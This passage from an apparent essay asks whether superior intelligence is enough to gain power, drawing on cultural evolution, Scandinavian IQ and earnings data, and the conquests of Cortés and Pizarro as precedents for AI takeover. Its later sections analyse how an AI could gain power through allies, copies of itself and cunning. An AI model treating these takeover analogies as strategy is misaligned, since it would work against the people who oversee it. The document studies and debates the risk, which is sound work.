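Other researchers dispute this account. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support population size as the explanation. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and other animals gave them more food for less work, in which case they gave up tools they no longer needed. The model shows how a group of intelligent people could lose technology, but Tasmania is not firm evidence that this has happened.

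### Whether culture needed intelligence first

Other animals also have culture, so culture alone cannot explain why humans dominate them. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to crack nuts with stones, but they do not build up improvements over the generations as people do. One reason may be that apes watching someone use a tool attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions that produced it.

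Henrich's formula suggests that a modest improvement in individual learning could make a great difference. If better copying lowered α/β from 10 to 5, the number of learners needed to keep a skill improving would fall from about 12,400 to about 83. A band of good learners could then accumulate knowledge that a whole region of slightly worse learners would lose. On this account, human culture depended on a threshold of individual intelligence, and humans gained power later, as their culture grew.

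Culture may have raised intelligence in turn. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored more cautiously. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves to become more intelligent. But the two species also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that sociability caused the difference.

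The argument about human dominance has the same difficulty, and it is worse here because a species has come to dominate in this way only once. Over several million years our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, while their hands changed and they developed language and learned to cooperate in large groups. Nobody can rerun evolution with bigger brains but no language, or find out what dolphins would have done with hands. If human power needed all of these changes together, it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible. We therefore cannot use the comparison to measure the returns to intelligence.

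### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more optimistic conclusion from human history. They define "power" as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans have it because of technology, not intelligence. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they have far better tools and knowledge, and can alter the planet's climate. They write that modern humans are, in that sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

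They regard AI as another of these tools. They think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people. They make an exception for tasks where speed matters, such as chess, but think there are few real-world tasks where human limits matter that much.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI's capability from its power. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough AI will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep a capable AI from gaining power. They suggest giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible.

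*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, asks how humans developed technology, if not through intelligence. This is a fair objection. Human biology may explain why people, unlike chimpanzees, could develop technology, even though it has hardly changed since before farming and so cannot explain why people have become more powerful since then.

According to the same reply, "human plus AI" wins almost by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. It adds that the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams, but that by around 2013 the human partner had become useless. The comparison has a deeper problem when the AI's goals differ from its users', because the team has the AI's abilities only as long as the AI cooperates, and whether people can keep it cooperating is the point in dispute.

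Recent results also count against the idea that human limits rarely matter outside tasks that need speed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI runs that produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Computer scientists had had more than twenty years to find such a refutation. The checked proof shows AI going beyond people in work that they had plenty of time to do, though it does not show that AI can gain power, since a proof gives its author no military force.

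By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on how slowly people and organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years.

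This argument is stronger on timing than on who ends up in control. Slow institutions give people time to prepare, but an AI that gains access slowly may still end up with a great deal of it. As well as relying on delay, Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform and more work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the comparison with a rival species. They think it is a mistake to see large language models as self-motivated agents in the making, and liken them to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people with limited minds pool what they know. A market price, for example, summarizes much of what individual buyers and sellers know. Farrell and Shalizi call the result of this pooling an "anthology intelligence", a term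 they take from the economist Brad DeLong. In their view, a language model also connects people, because it puts its users in touch with the people who wrote the text it learned from.

The comparison to a library explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is less convincing as an account of what AI systems now do, since libraries do not carry out projects. Genewein and colleagues list several feats, including an AI system converting a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that models trained to do well on average may handle anything new badly. That may be true in many offices, but the new mathematical results show that there are exceptions.

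### What a machine would inherit

If accumulated culture made humans powerful, a single brilliant machine with no ancestors or tribe could still draw on that culture, because language models are trained on much of what people have written down. For example, a model could learn how to prepare nardoo, which Burke and Wills did not know, because somebody has since recorded the method. It would still lack knowledge that nobody has recorded, including the unwritten knowledge inside firms.

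An AI can learn from more books than any one person has read, but this alone does not put it ahead of humanity as a whole, which has the same books. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. An AI can take in several books within seconds, speed up its thinking, hold far more in memory and move to a better computer. The other two advantages matter most for culture. People can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, so the copy has its skills as soon as it starts to run, whereas a human apprentice may spend years learning a skill from a master and usually learns it imperfectly. The copies can also share their experiences in much more detail than speech or writing allows.

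In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces the shortfall α to zero, so even a tiny group would lose no skill between generations. But it may also remove the variation that produces improvements. If every copy thinks alike and has the same experiences, β is zero too, and average skill doesn't change. A million copies would have to try different things to learn much more than one copy would. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI instances could do this by working in many places at once and pooling the results, and think it plausible that a superintelligence's culture would eventually develop much faster than ours. They caution that a record of someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to act.

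So a machine might not need ancestors or a tribe if it had enough computers and its copies worked together. This removes one objection to the claim that superior intelligence is enough to gain power, but it makes the machine depend on hardware that people own. Our ancestors found their own food, and no chimpanzee understood what they were becoming or tried to prevent it. But people build the machines, supply their electricity and are already arguing about how to control them. Human dominance over apes is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer can take power from opponents who see it coming and control what it needs.

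## Population studies: whether the most intelligent people earn and rule the most

Comparing people with each other shows what intelligence adds more clearly than comparing them with chimpanzees, because people have the same kind of body and can live under the same laws. The differences between people are far smaller, but researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of careers instead of relying on a single case. If intelligence brings power, people with high test scores should on average gain more of it. Critics of the claim that intelligence is enough observe that the cleverest people rarely run companies or countries, and Barak and Edelman cite Swedish test scores in support.

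Psychologists often report test results as IQ, a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

### Swedish politicians and chief executives

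For several decades the Swedish military tested nearly every young man in the country, usually at 18. The test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial problems and technical understanding. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth of men and 9 for the top 4 per cent. The men took the test before they had careers, so later success cannot have raised their scores.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores with records of all the people who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. There were over 200,000 of them, and about 50,000 won a seat. Scores were available only for men born between 1951 and 1980. The average was 5.1 in the population, 5.6 among unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament. On the IQ scale, the mayors would average about 110 and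 the members of parliament about 113.

So scores generally rise with political rank, but the mayors scored slightly lower than ordinary members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential. The politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the population, so a privileged upbringing does not explain most of their advantage. They also scored higher than their siblings on leadership, which military psychologists rated after an interview. Either quality could have helped them win office, so the comparison does not prove that intelligence did.

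The next table gives average scores and earnings in 2011 for some of the occupations that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. The scores cover men only.

| Occupation | Test score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
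| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |

Doctors have the highest test scores but earn a third as much as the heads of large companies, who have the highest leadership scores. However, the two scores are not fully independent, because the psychologists saw each man's test result before interviewing him and gave leadership scores only to men who scored at least 5 on the test.

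Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military archive to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), scored higher on the intelligence test than 83 per cent of men. Men in the top 4 per cent for intelligence were roughly four times as common among these executives as in the population, but they made up only about 17 per cent of the group.

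The executives stood out more for what Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability, which includes persistence and emotional stability. The median large-company executive scored higher than 92 per cent of men on that measure and was taller than 74 per cent of them. Adams and colleagues calculated that an extra centimetre of height predicted becoming a chief executive about as strongly as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

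The three traits explain little of the executives' pay. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the professions in the comparison, and allowing for all three traits reduced the figure only to 9.7. Founders who ran their own companies had slightly lower scores than the heads of companies that no family controlled. Founders are a slightly closer comparison for a machine that starts with nothing, because they have to build a company before they can run it. But the study left out businesses with fewer than five employees and has little information on how much money or help the founders began with.

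### Regression to the mean

These modest scores are consistent with intelligence remaining useful above an IQ of about 115. When two things are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme in one are on average less extreme in the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The tallest fathers, for example, usually have sons who are tall but shorter than they are.

A realistic correlation between intelligence and power is around 0.3. In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for people in such studies varying less in intelligence than the general population. The correlation was higher when observers judged a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a written test. This may be because looking clever helps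 more than being clever, or because people assume that a successful leader must be clever.

Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. Someone more powerful than 999,999 out of every million people is 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. That person's expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.43 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 121. Many students at a good university have an IQ that high.

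Yet intelligence helps at every level in this example. Someone with an IQ of 160 has about one chance in 10,000 of being that powerful, a hundred times the average. But only about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, so they hold fewer than one in 200 of the top positions. The rest go to people with lower IQs who were luckier or had more of the other qualities needed to gain power.

The Swedish executives fit this model quite well. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, the model predicts that he would have an IQ of about 114, higher than 82 per cent of people. The actual figure was 83 per cent. One matching figure proves little, but the executives' modest scores are about what we should expect if intelligence keeps helping even at the highest levels.

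Selection on several traits at once has a similar effect. If a job goes only to people in the top tenth for each of intelligence, persistence and charm, and the three traits are unrelated, one person in a thousand qualifies. Those people have an average IQ of about 126, whereas the most intelligent one in a thousand average about 150. Nobody could get this job without being intelligent, but an observer who compared the two averages might think that intelligence hardly mattered.

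In this second example, unlike in the first, extra intelligence stops helping once someone has reached the top tenth. Both examples produce leaders with modest scores, so we cannot tell from leaders' scores whether extra intelligence stops helping at some point.

### Whether the benefit levels off

Comparing top earners with the people just below them would give better evidence. If earnings and IQ have a correlation of 0.3, expected IQ is about 106 at the edge of the top 10 per cent of earners, 110 at the edge of the top 1 per cent and 114 at the edge of the top 0.1 per cent. The differences are small, but expected IQ keeps rising with earnings, so regression to the mean would not explain it if real scores stopped rising.

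*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, who earned about half as much (Linköping University, 2023). The study found a weaker plateau in scores as occupational prestige rose.

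A 2023 post on the blog Wash Park Prophet points out that the top 1 per cent of this sample was only about 590 men. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same pattern in Finland, which also tests its conscripts. He had complete records for 336,000 men and measured their earnings from age 35 to 45, as the Swedish study did. He found no plateau. Average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings range, and 29 per cent of men in the top 1 per cent for earnings had the highest possible test score. In the Swedish data, the share with the highest score fell steeply among the top 3 per cent of earners.

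Terviö's result is more convincing because his data were biased against it. The Finnish records replaced each wage in the top 1 per cent with that group's median, which hides differences among the highest earners. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. In both countries, the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and the link between ability and earnings was again steepest at the top. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

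So the highest earners seem to be about equally intelligent in all three countries. The studies differ on whether the people just below them are equally intelligent too. Terviö called this difference a mystery. A blog post, Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, suggests that the Swedish plateau fades by the twentieth year of a career, but this can't be the whole explanation because Terviö had matched the ages. The Finnish figures also include business income, while the Swedish ones cover only wages, so the Swedish study may have missed some clever people who made their money as owners.

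Even a genuine plateau could have more to do with luck than with the usefulness of intelligence. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model, published by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in 2012, in which simulated people with different levels of skill repeatedly attempt a task and each success makes the next one more likely. When this effect is strong, the most successful people are on average less skilled than people who did somewhat less well. Skill still improves everyone's chances, but moderately skilled people are so much more common than brilliant ones that the lucky ones among them fill most of the top places.

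Risk-taking can also put less able people on top. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model in which many firms compete to perform best, and the winner tends to be the one whose results vary most, even if its average is poor. Suppose careful investors average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while gamblers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A gambler is then almost 200 times as likely as a careful investor to score above 5. If the groups are the same size, nearly everyone who scores above 5 will be a gambler, although careful investors usually do better.

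To test whether superior intelligence is enough to gain power, it is more useful to look at how intelligent people fare than to measure the intelligence of successful people. Terviö did this and found that average earnings rose with test scores throughout the range. Men in the top 1 per cent for test scores were among the country's top 1 per cent of wage earners in 11 per cent of the years he observed. That is a large advantage, even allowing for the above-average earnings of men their age, but in most years they were not among the top earners.

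British figures also show a modest but fairly steady benefit. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, studied 5,858 people born in one week of 1970. Test scores at age 10 correlated at 0.21 with household income at 46 and at 0.13 with savings. Most financial measures moved in one direction as ability rose. Debt was an exception, since people with low and high scores both tended to owe less than people in the middle.

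Leadership may be different, because leaders need other people to follow them. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton tested this in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in private companies and asked the managers' colleagues to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted in 1985 that the best leaders would be about 1.2 standard deviations more intelligent than their group, reasoning that people find it hard to follow someone whose thinking they can't understand.

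This is the best evidence that too much intelligence can be a disadvantage, but it concerns how colleagues saw the managers, not how much power the managers gained. Few of the 379 managers had very high scores, so the downward part of the curve rests on little data. If the disadvantage arises because clever people explain themselves badly, it may not affect a mind that can explain the same plan equally well to a physicist and a child.

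### Whether clever people want other careers

Perhaps the most intelligent people could rule but would rather do something else. Swedish doctors, for example, score very well on intelligence tests, and most chose to treat patients. If preference explains the pattern, we can learn little from the careers of intelligent people about an AI that does want power.

Adams and colleagues tested this explanation. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of intelligence, noncognitive ability and height than the median head of a large company. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, and 3,610 of those ran smaller companies. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head. These men had chosen the right kind of career, but most were still far from the top. Some may not have wanted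 the top job, with its long hours, but this is unlikely to be true of nearly all of them. Each large company has only one chief executive, so most capable candidates will miss out even if they want the job.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, has followed people with much higher ability than most studies can measure. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 members who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at 13. By middle age, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The group had 681 patents in total.

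These rates are far higher than in the general population. Earlier reports from the study found that, within the top 1 per cent, people in the top quarter by ability earned more doctorates and patents than people in the bottom quarter. This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120. In another group, of 320 people whose mathematical or verbal reasoning put them in the top one in 10,000, 44 per cent had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans.

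Much of this success was in research and invention, where people can often judge a piece of work without trusting or obeying the person who did it. Terviö cites a similar finding from Finland, where about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a test of visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median. The American study cannot separate the effects of ability from those of everything that came with it. Its members knew early that they were unusually talented, and some took accelerated courses. The study also does not show how many of them tried to gain power over other people and failed.

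### Beyond the human range

The calculation that reconciled modest intelligence scores among the most powerful people with the sufficiency claim can also be used against that claim. Suppose a machine is 10 standard deviations more intelligent than the average person. If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3, the machine's expected power is 3 standard deviations above average, about the level of the most powerful person in a group of 740. It would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of being as powerful as the top one in a million people. A critic could take this as evidence that even an astonishingly intelligent machine would probably not gain much power.

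The result depends heavily on the correlation, as the next table shows.

| Correlation between intelligence and power | Expected IQ of a one-in-a-million power-holder | Expected power of a mind 10 standard deviations above average in intelligence | That mind's chance of one-in-a-million power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 114 | 2 standard deviations above average | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 121 | 3 standard deviations above average | 3% |
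| 0.5 | 136 | 5 standard deviations above average | 61% |

Studies of leadership and income disagree enough to change the answer completely. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between test scores and earnings after adjusting for age, education, type of work and place. This figure probably understates the benefit of intelligence, since intelligence raises earnings partly by helping people get an education. The Finnish and Norwegian figures for the top 1 per cent of earners would fit a correlation of nearly 0.4.

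The main problem is the lack of data on extremely high intelligence, which a more precise correlation would not solve. Among eight billion people, the most intelligent should be a little over 6 standard deviations above average. The Swedish test can't distinguish people near that level, because its top score covers everyone with an IQ above about 126. IQ also mainly ranks people against one another, so we can't use it to determine what a mind at 10 standard deviations could do, or whether the step from 6 to 10 is a small improvement or a wholly new kind of thinking.

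The scale for power has the same defect. The owner of a big company may be 4 standard deviations above average, and the president of a country with nuclear weapons 5. On a bell curve, that gap is the same size as the one between an average worker and a supervisor.

The correlation between intelligence and power also depends on how much people differ in other ways. If some people inherit fortunes and others inherit debts, intelligence will explain only a small part of the differences in power, even if every extra IQ point is very useful. If everyone started with the same money and contacts, the correlation would be higher, although intelligence would be no more useful. A machine might start with no legal rights but a million copies of itself, unlike any conscript.

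If a chimpanzee is 10 standard deviations less intelligent than the average person, the line, extended downwards, predicts that it has as much power as the weakest person in a group of 740. The real gap in power is vastly wider. Intelligence may not be the only reason for that, but the failure shows that a correlation among humans can badly underestimate a gap between humans and something else. The line could also overestimate a superintelligence's power, if its progress soon came to depend on money or permission that it couldn't get by thinking more. We can't tell from population studies which error is more likely.

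### Nations and their average scores

Looking only at individual careers may understate what intelligence achieves, because clever people also help those around them, as the economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015). Within a country, one extra IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent higher wages, while across countries, one extra point in the national average is associated with about 6 per cent higher income per person. At those rates, ten extra points would correspond to 10 per cent higher wages for a person but nearly 80 per cent higher income per person for a nation.

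Jones's explanation is that people with higher scores save more, cooperate better and vote for better-informed policies, all of which benefit their neighbours. Teamwork can multiply the gains. Suppose five workers make a product together, each does their part properly 80 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the product. About 33 per cent of the products will be sound. Raising one worker's success rate to 90 per cent increases the number of sound products by 12.5 per cent, but raising all five workers' rates to 90 per cent increases it by about 80 per cent.

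He also collected experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. For every extra 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test, its students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often. Universities differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

The evidence from comparing countries is much weaker. Many studies of national IQ, including some of Jones's, have used figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen first published in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). Lynn and Vanhanen covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and estimated the rest from countries they thought similar. Some of the results came from small or plainly unsuitable samples, such as the figure for Equatorial Guinea,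 which came from children with developmental disabilities in Spain.

Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas reviewed the evidence for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated an average IQ of about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe, since people with little schooling may never have seen puzzles like those in the tests. In 2022 the anthropologist Rebecca Sear concluded that the national IQ datasets were not accurate, unbiased or comparable enough to rely on in research. Errors this large, mostly affecting poor countries, could create much of the pattern the datasets are supposed to show.

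International school tests use far better samples, and the economies of countries that do well on them have tended to grow faster. But richer countries can also spend more on schools, food and health care, all of which raise scores. Average IQ rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. So even with good data, a correlation alone could not show how much of a nation's wealth comes from its people's intelligence.

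Jones's idea about cooperation does not depend on the national figures, and it could apply to AI systems that work together as well as to people. A lone machine would gain only as much from its intelligence as an individual does, while a large population of cooperating copies might gain something closer to what a nation does. But Jones's argument is about prosperity, and in his account the neighbours of clever people get much of the benefit, becoming richer without losing any power to them.

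## Historical cases: conquest, office and the need for supporters

Population studies rarely include anyone who started with very little and went on to rule millions, but there are a few historical examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 450 men, and in 1521 he accepted the surrender of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI might take over the world in a similar way.

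Kokotajlo's other examples are Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops. Kokotajlo was answering people who assumed that an AI starting in a laboratory would need godlike abilities because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The three conquerors were never that strong. He credits their success to somewhat better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you".

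### Cortés and his allies

Cortés nearly failed within weeks of marching inland. In September 1519 his 300 Spaniards fought the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. Spanish crossbows, guns and light cannon broke up the Tlaxcaltecs' formations, but the Spaniards were too few to take advantage of this. HistoryNet puts their losses at 50 dead, with most of the rest wounded, and estimates that their porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of heavy fighting. Then the Tlaxcaltecs stopped attacking and became his allies.

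The Tlaxcaltecs had good reasons to ally with the Spanish. They were slowly losing their war with the Aztecs, and because both sides used the same weapons and tactics, neither could easily break the other's line. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, the anthropologist Ross Hassig (2016) argues that the Tlaxcaltecs saw how Spanish weapons could open gaps in the Aztec line for their own much larger forces. Cortés claimed credit for the alliance, but Hassig has no doubt that the Tlaxcaltecs initiated it. The table follows Hassig's account of the conquest.

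| Date | Spaniards with Cortés | Indigenous allies with him | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1519 | About 300 | 40 to 50 warriors, 200 porters | He marched inland, leaving a third of his men on the coast |
| May 1520 | 266 | None | He left Tenochtitlan and defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him |
| June 1520 | About 1,300 | 2,000 warriors | He returned to Tenochtitlan, which had risen after his men massacred unarmed people at a festival |
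| July 1520 | Fewer than 500 | Unknown | He reached Tlaxcala after losing over 860 Spaniards and all his cannon |
| May 1521 | About 600 | 60,000 to 75,000 | He began the final assault on the city, with 13 ships on the lake around it |

In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the attackers. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without indigenous allies. The Tlaxcaltecs supplied warriors, food and local knowledge, and they sheltered the Spaniards after their disastrous retreat from the capital in 1520. Another ally was a contender for the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city. When the allied army arrived, its king fled, which gave Cortés a secure base beside the lake.

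Superior weapons made the Spaniards valuable allies, but did not make them invincible. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. That doubt is reasonable if the 500 had to fight alone. But if they had been Tlaxcaltecs supported by 60,000 of their countrymen, their army would have been much like the one that took Tenochtitlan.

Cortés was also lucky. The troops who came to arrest him brought smallpox, and after he defeated them they joined him, more than tripling his Spanish force.

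### Smallpox

Smallpox reached the Valley of Mexico in October 1520 and, by Hassig's estimate, killed about 40 per cent of the population of central Mexico within a year. Historians dispute the figure. Francis Brooks argued that the epidemic was mild. Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) compared a wide range of Spanish and indigenous sources and rejected Brooks's argument, concluding that the death rate from smallpox was well above that in Europe at the time, but below half.

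Smallpox killed Cuitlahua, the Aztec ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out, after about 80 days in power. It also killed allies of Cortés, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcaltec lord who had argued for standing by him. Most of the Spaniards would have had it as children and been immune. The deaths gave Cortés positions to fill. He wrote to the king that many chieftains were dying and that people wanted him to appoint their successors.

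Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas, so they are weak evidence of the value of cunning or slightly better weapons. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if it had destroyed 90 per cent of Native Americans' strength, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett answered that a society losing that many people also loses its ability to organise. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories.

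The order of events partly supports both of them. Cortés had won over the Tlaxcaltecs and entered the capital before the epidemic began, so smallpox cannot explain those successes. But his first attempt to hold the capital, before smallpox reached it, ended in a rout in which he lost nearly two thirds of his Spaniards. His victory came after the disease had killed one Aztec ruler and left his successor little time to restore the loyalty of subject cities.

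### How cunning Cortés was

To avoid hindsight bias, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before he read a nineteenth-century history of the conquests, and later scored them in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. He found that the Aztecs had understood Spanish cannon, cavalry and night fighting too late. But he was surprised by how good their information about Cortés was, and he left open whether they had been worse at diplomacy than the Spanish.

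The most striking evidence of Cortés's cunning is the story that he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Hassig accepts the story and dates the capture to six days after the Spaniards arrived, but the historian Matthew Restall does not accept it. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), Restall says many of the supposed facts he examined turned out not to be facts. According to Kirkus Reviews, most of the story of Moctezuma's submission comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain. Cortés had reason to exaggerate, because he had disobeyed orders and needed to justify himself.

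Restall thinks the Spaniards controlled much less than they claimed, according to *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's book of the same title. In Restall's account, Cortés was a mediocrity before and after the conquest, and other Spanish captains made the key decisions. Moctezuma was not a prisoner, and he kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities. Restall sees the final siege as largely a war between factions of the local nobility.

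Some of this is hard to prove, since it requires guessing at Moctezuma's motives. But the broader correction doesn't depend on Restall alone. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review of one of his earlier books, complained that other historians had already debunked many of the same myths. If the correction is right, the conquest is better evidence of the power a newcomer can gain by being useful to one side in somebody else's war than of the power of cunning.

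The Tlaxcaltecs probably thought they were using the Spaniards, and for two years they were right. Rulers in central Mexico usually took tribute from defeated cities and let them run their own affairs. Spain wanted direct control, and Carballo thinks this difference explains why the allies expected a different outcome. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years. People who help an AI for their own purposes could make a similar mistake. However, Spain could keep sending ships and settlers while further epidemics weakened its former allies, whereas an AI on its own would have no such country to support it.

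### Pizarro, Afonso and the expeditions that failed

Pizarro reached Peru just after the emperor Atahualpa had won a civil war that broke out after an epidemic killed the previous emperor. He invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his unarmed followers and took him prisoner. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive, and after killing him they ruled through other Inca nobles. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the old capital, Cuzco.

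Kokotajlo's reading suggests that Pizarro had questioned Cortés about his methods beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Pizarro could not read, and nothing suggests that he was more intelligent than Atahualpa, but he knew a trick that Atahualpa had never heard of. His success is therefore evidence about what knowledge can do rather than unusual intelligence, though a superintelligence might be able to invent such tricks instead of learning them from others.

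Afonso is the best counterexample to the view that disease explains these conquests. He benefited from neither plague nor civil war, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. But he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* points out that the Portuguese remained one minor power among many in India, and achieved little in Japan and even less in China.

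Choosing three famous winners also makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation cannot be a coincidence, and that there were not many failed attempts for every success. When an audience member asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes.

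Some of those failures involved the same people. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and took about 300 men inland, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro in Peru, later spent three years crossing what is now the southern United States with about 600 men, and died there. These men had much the same weapons and experience as the winners, but they did not find a rich, centralised empire whose enemies were ready to help them.

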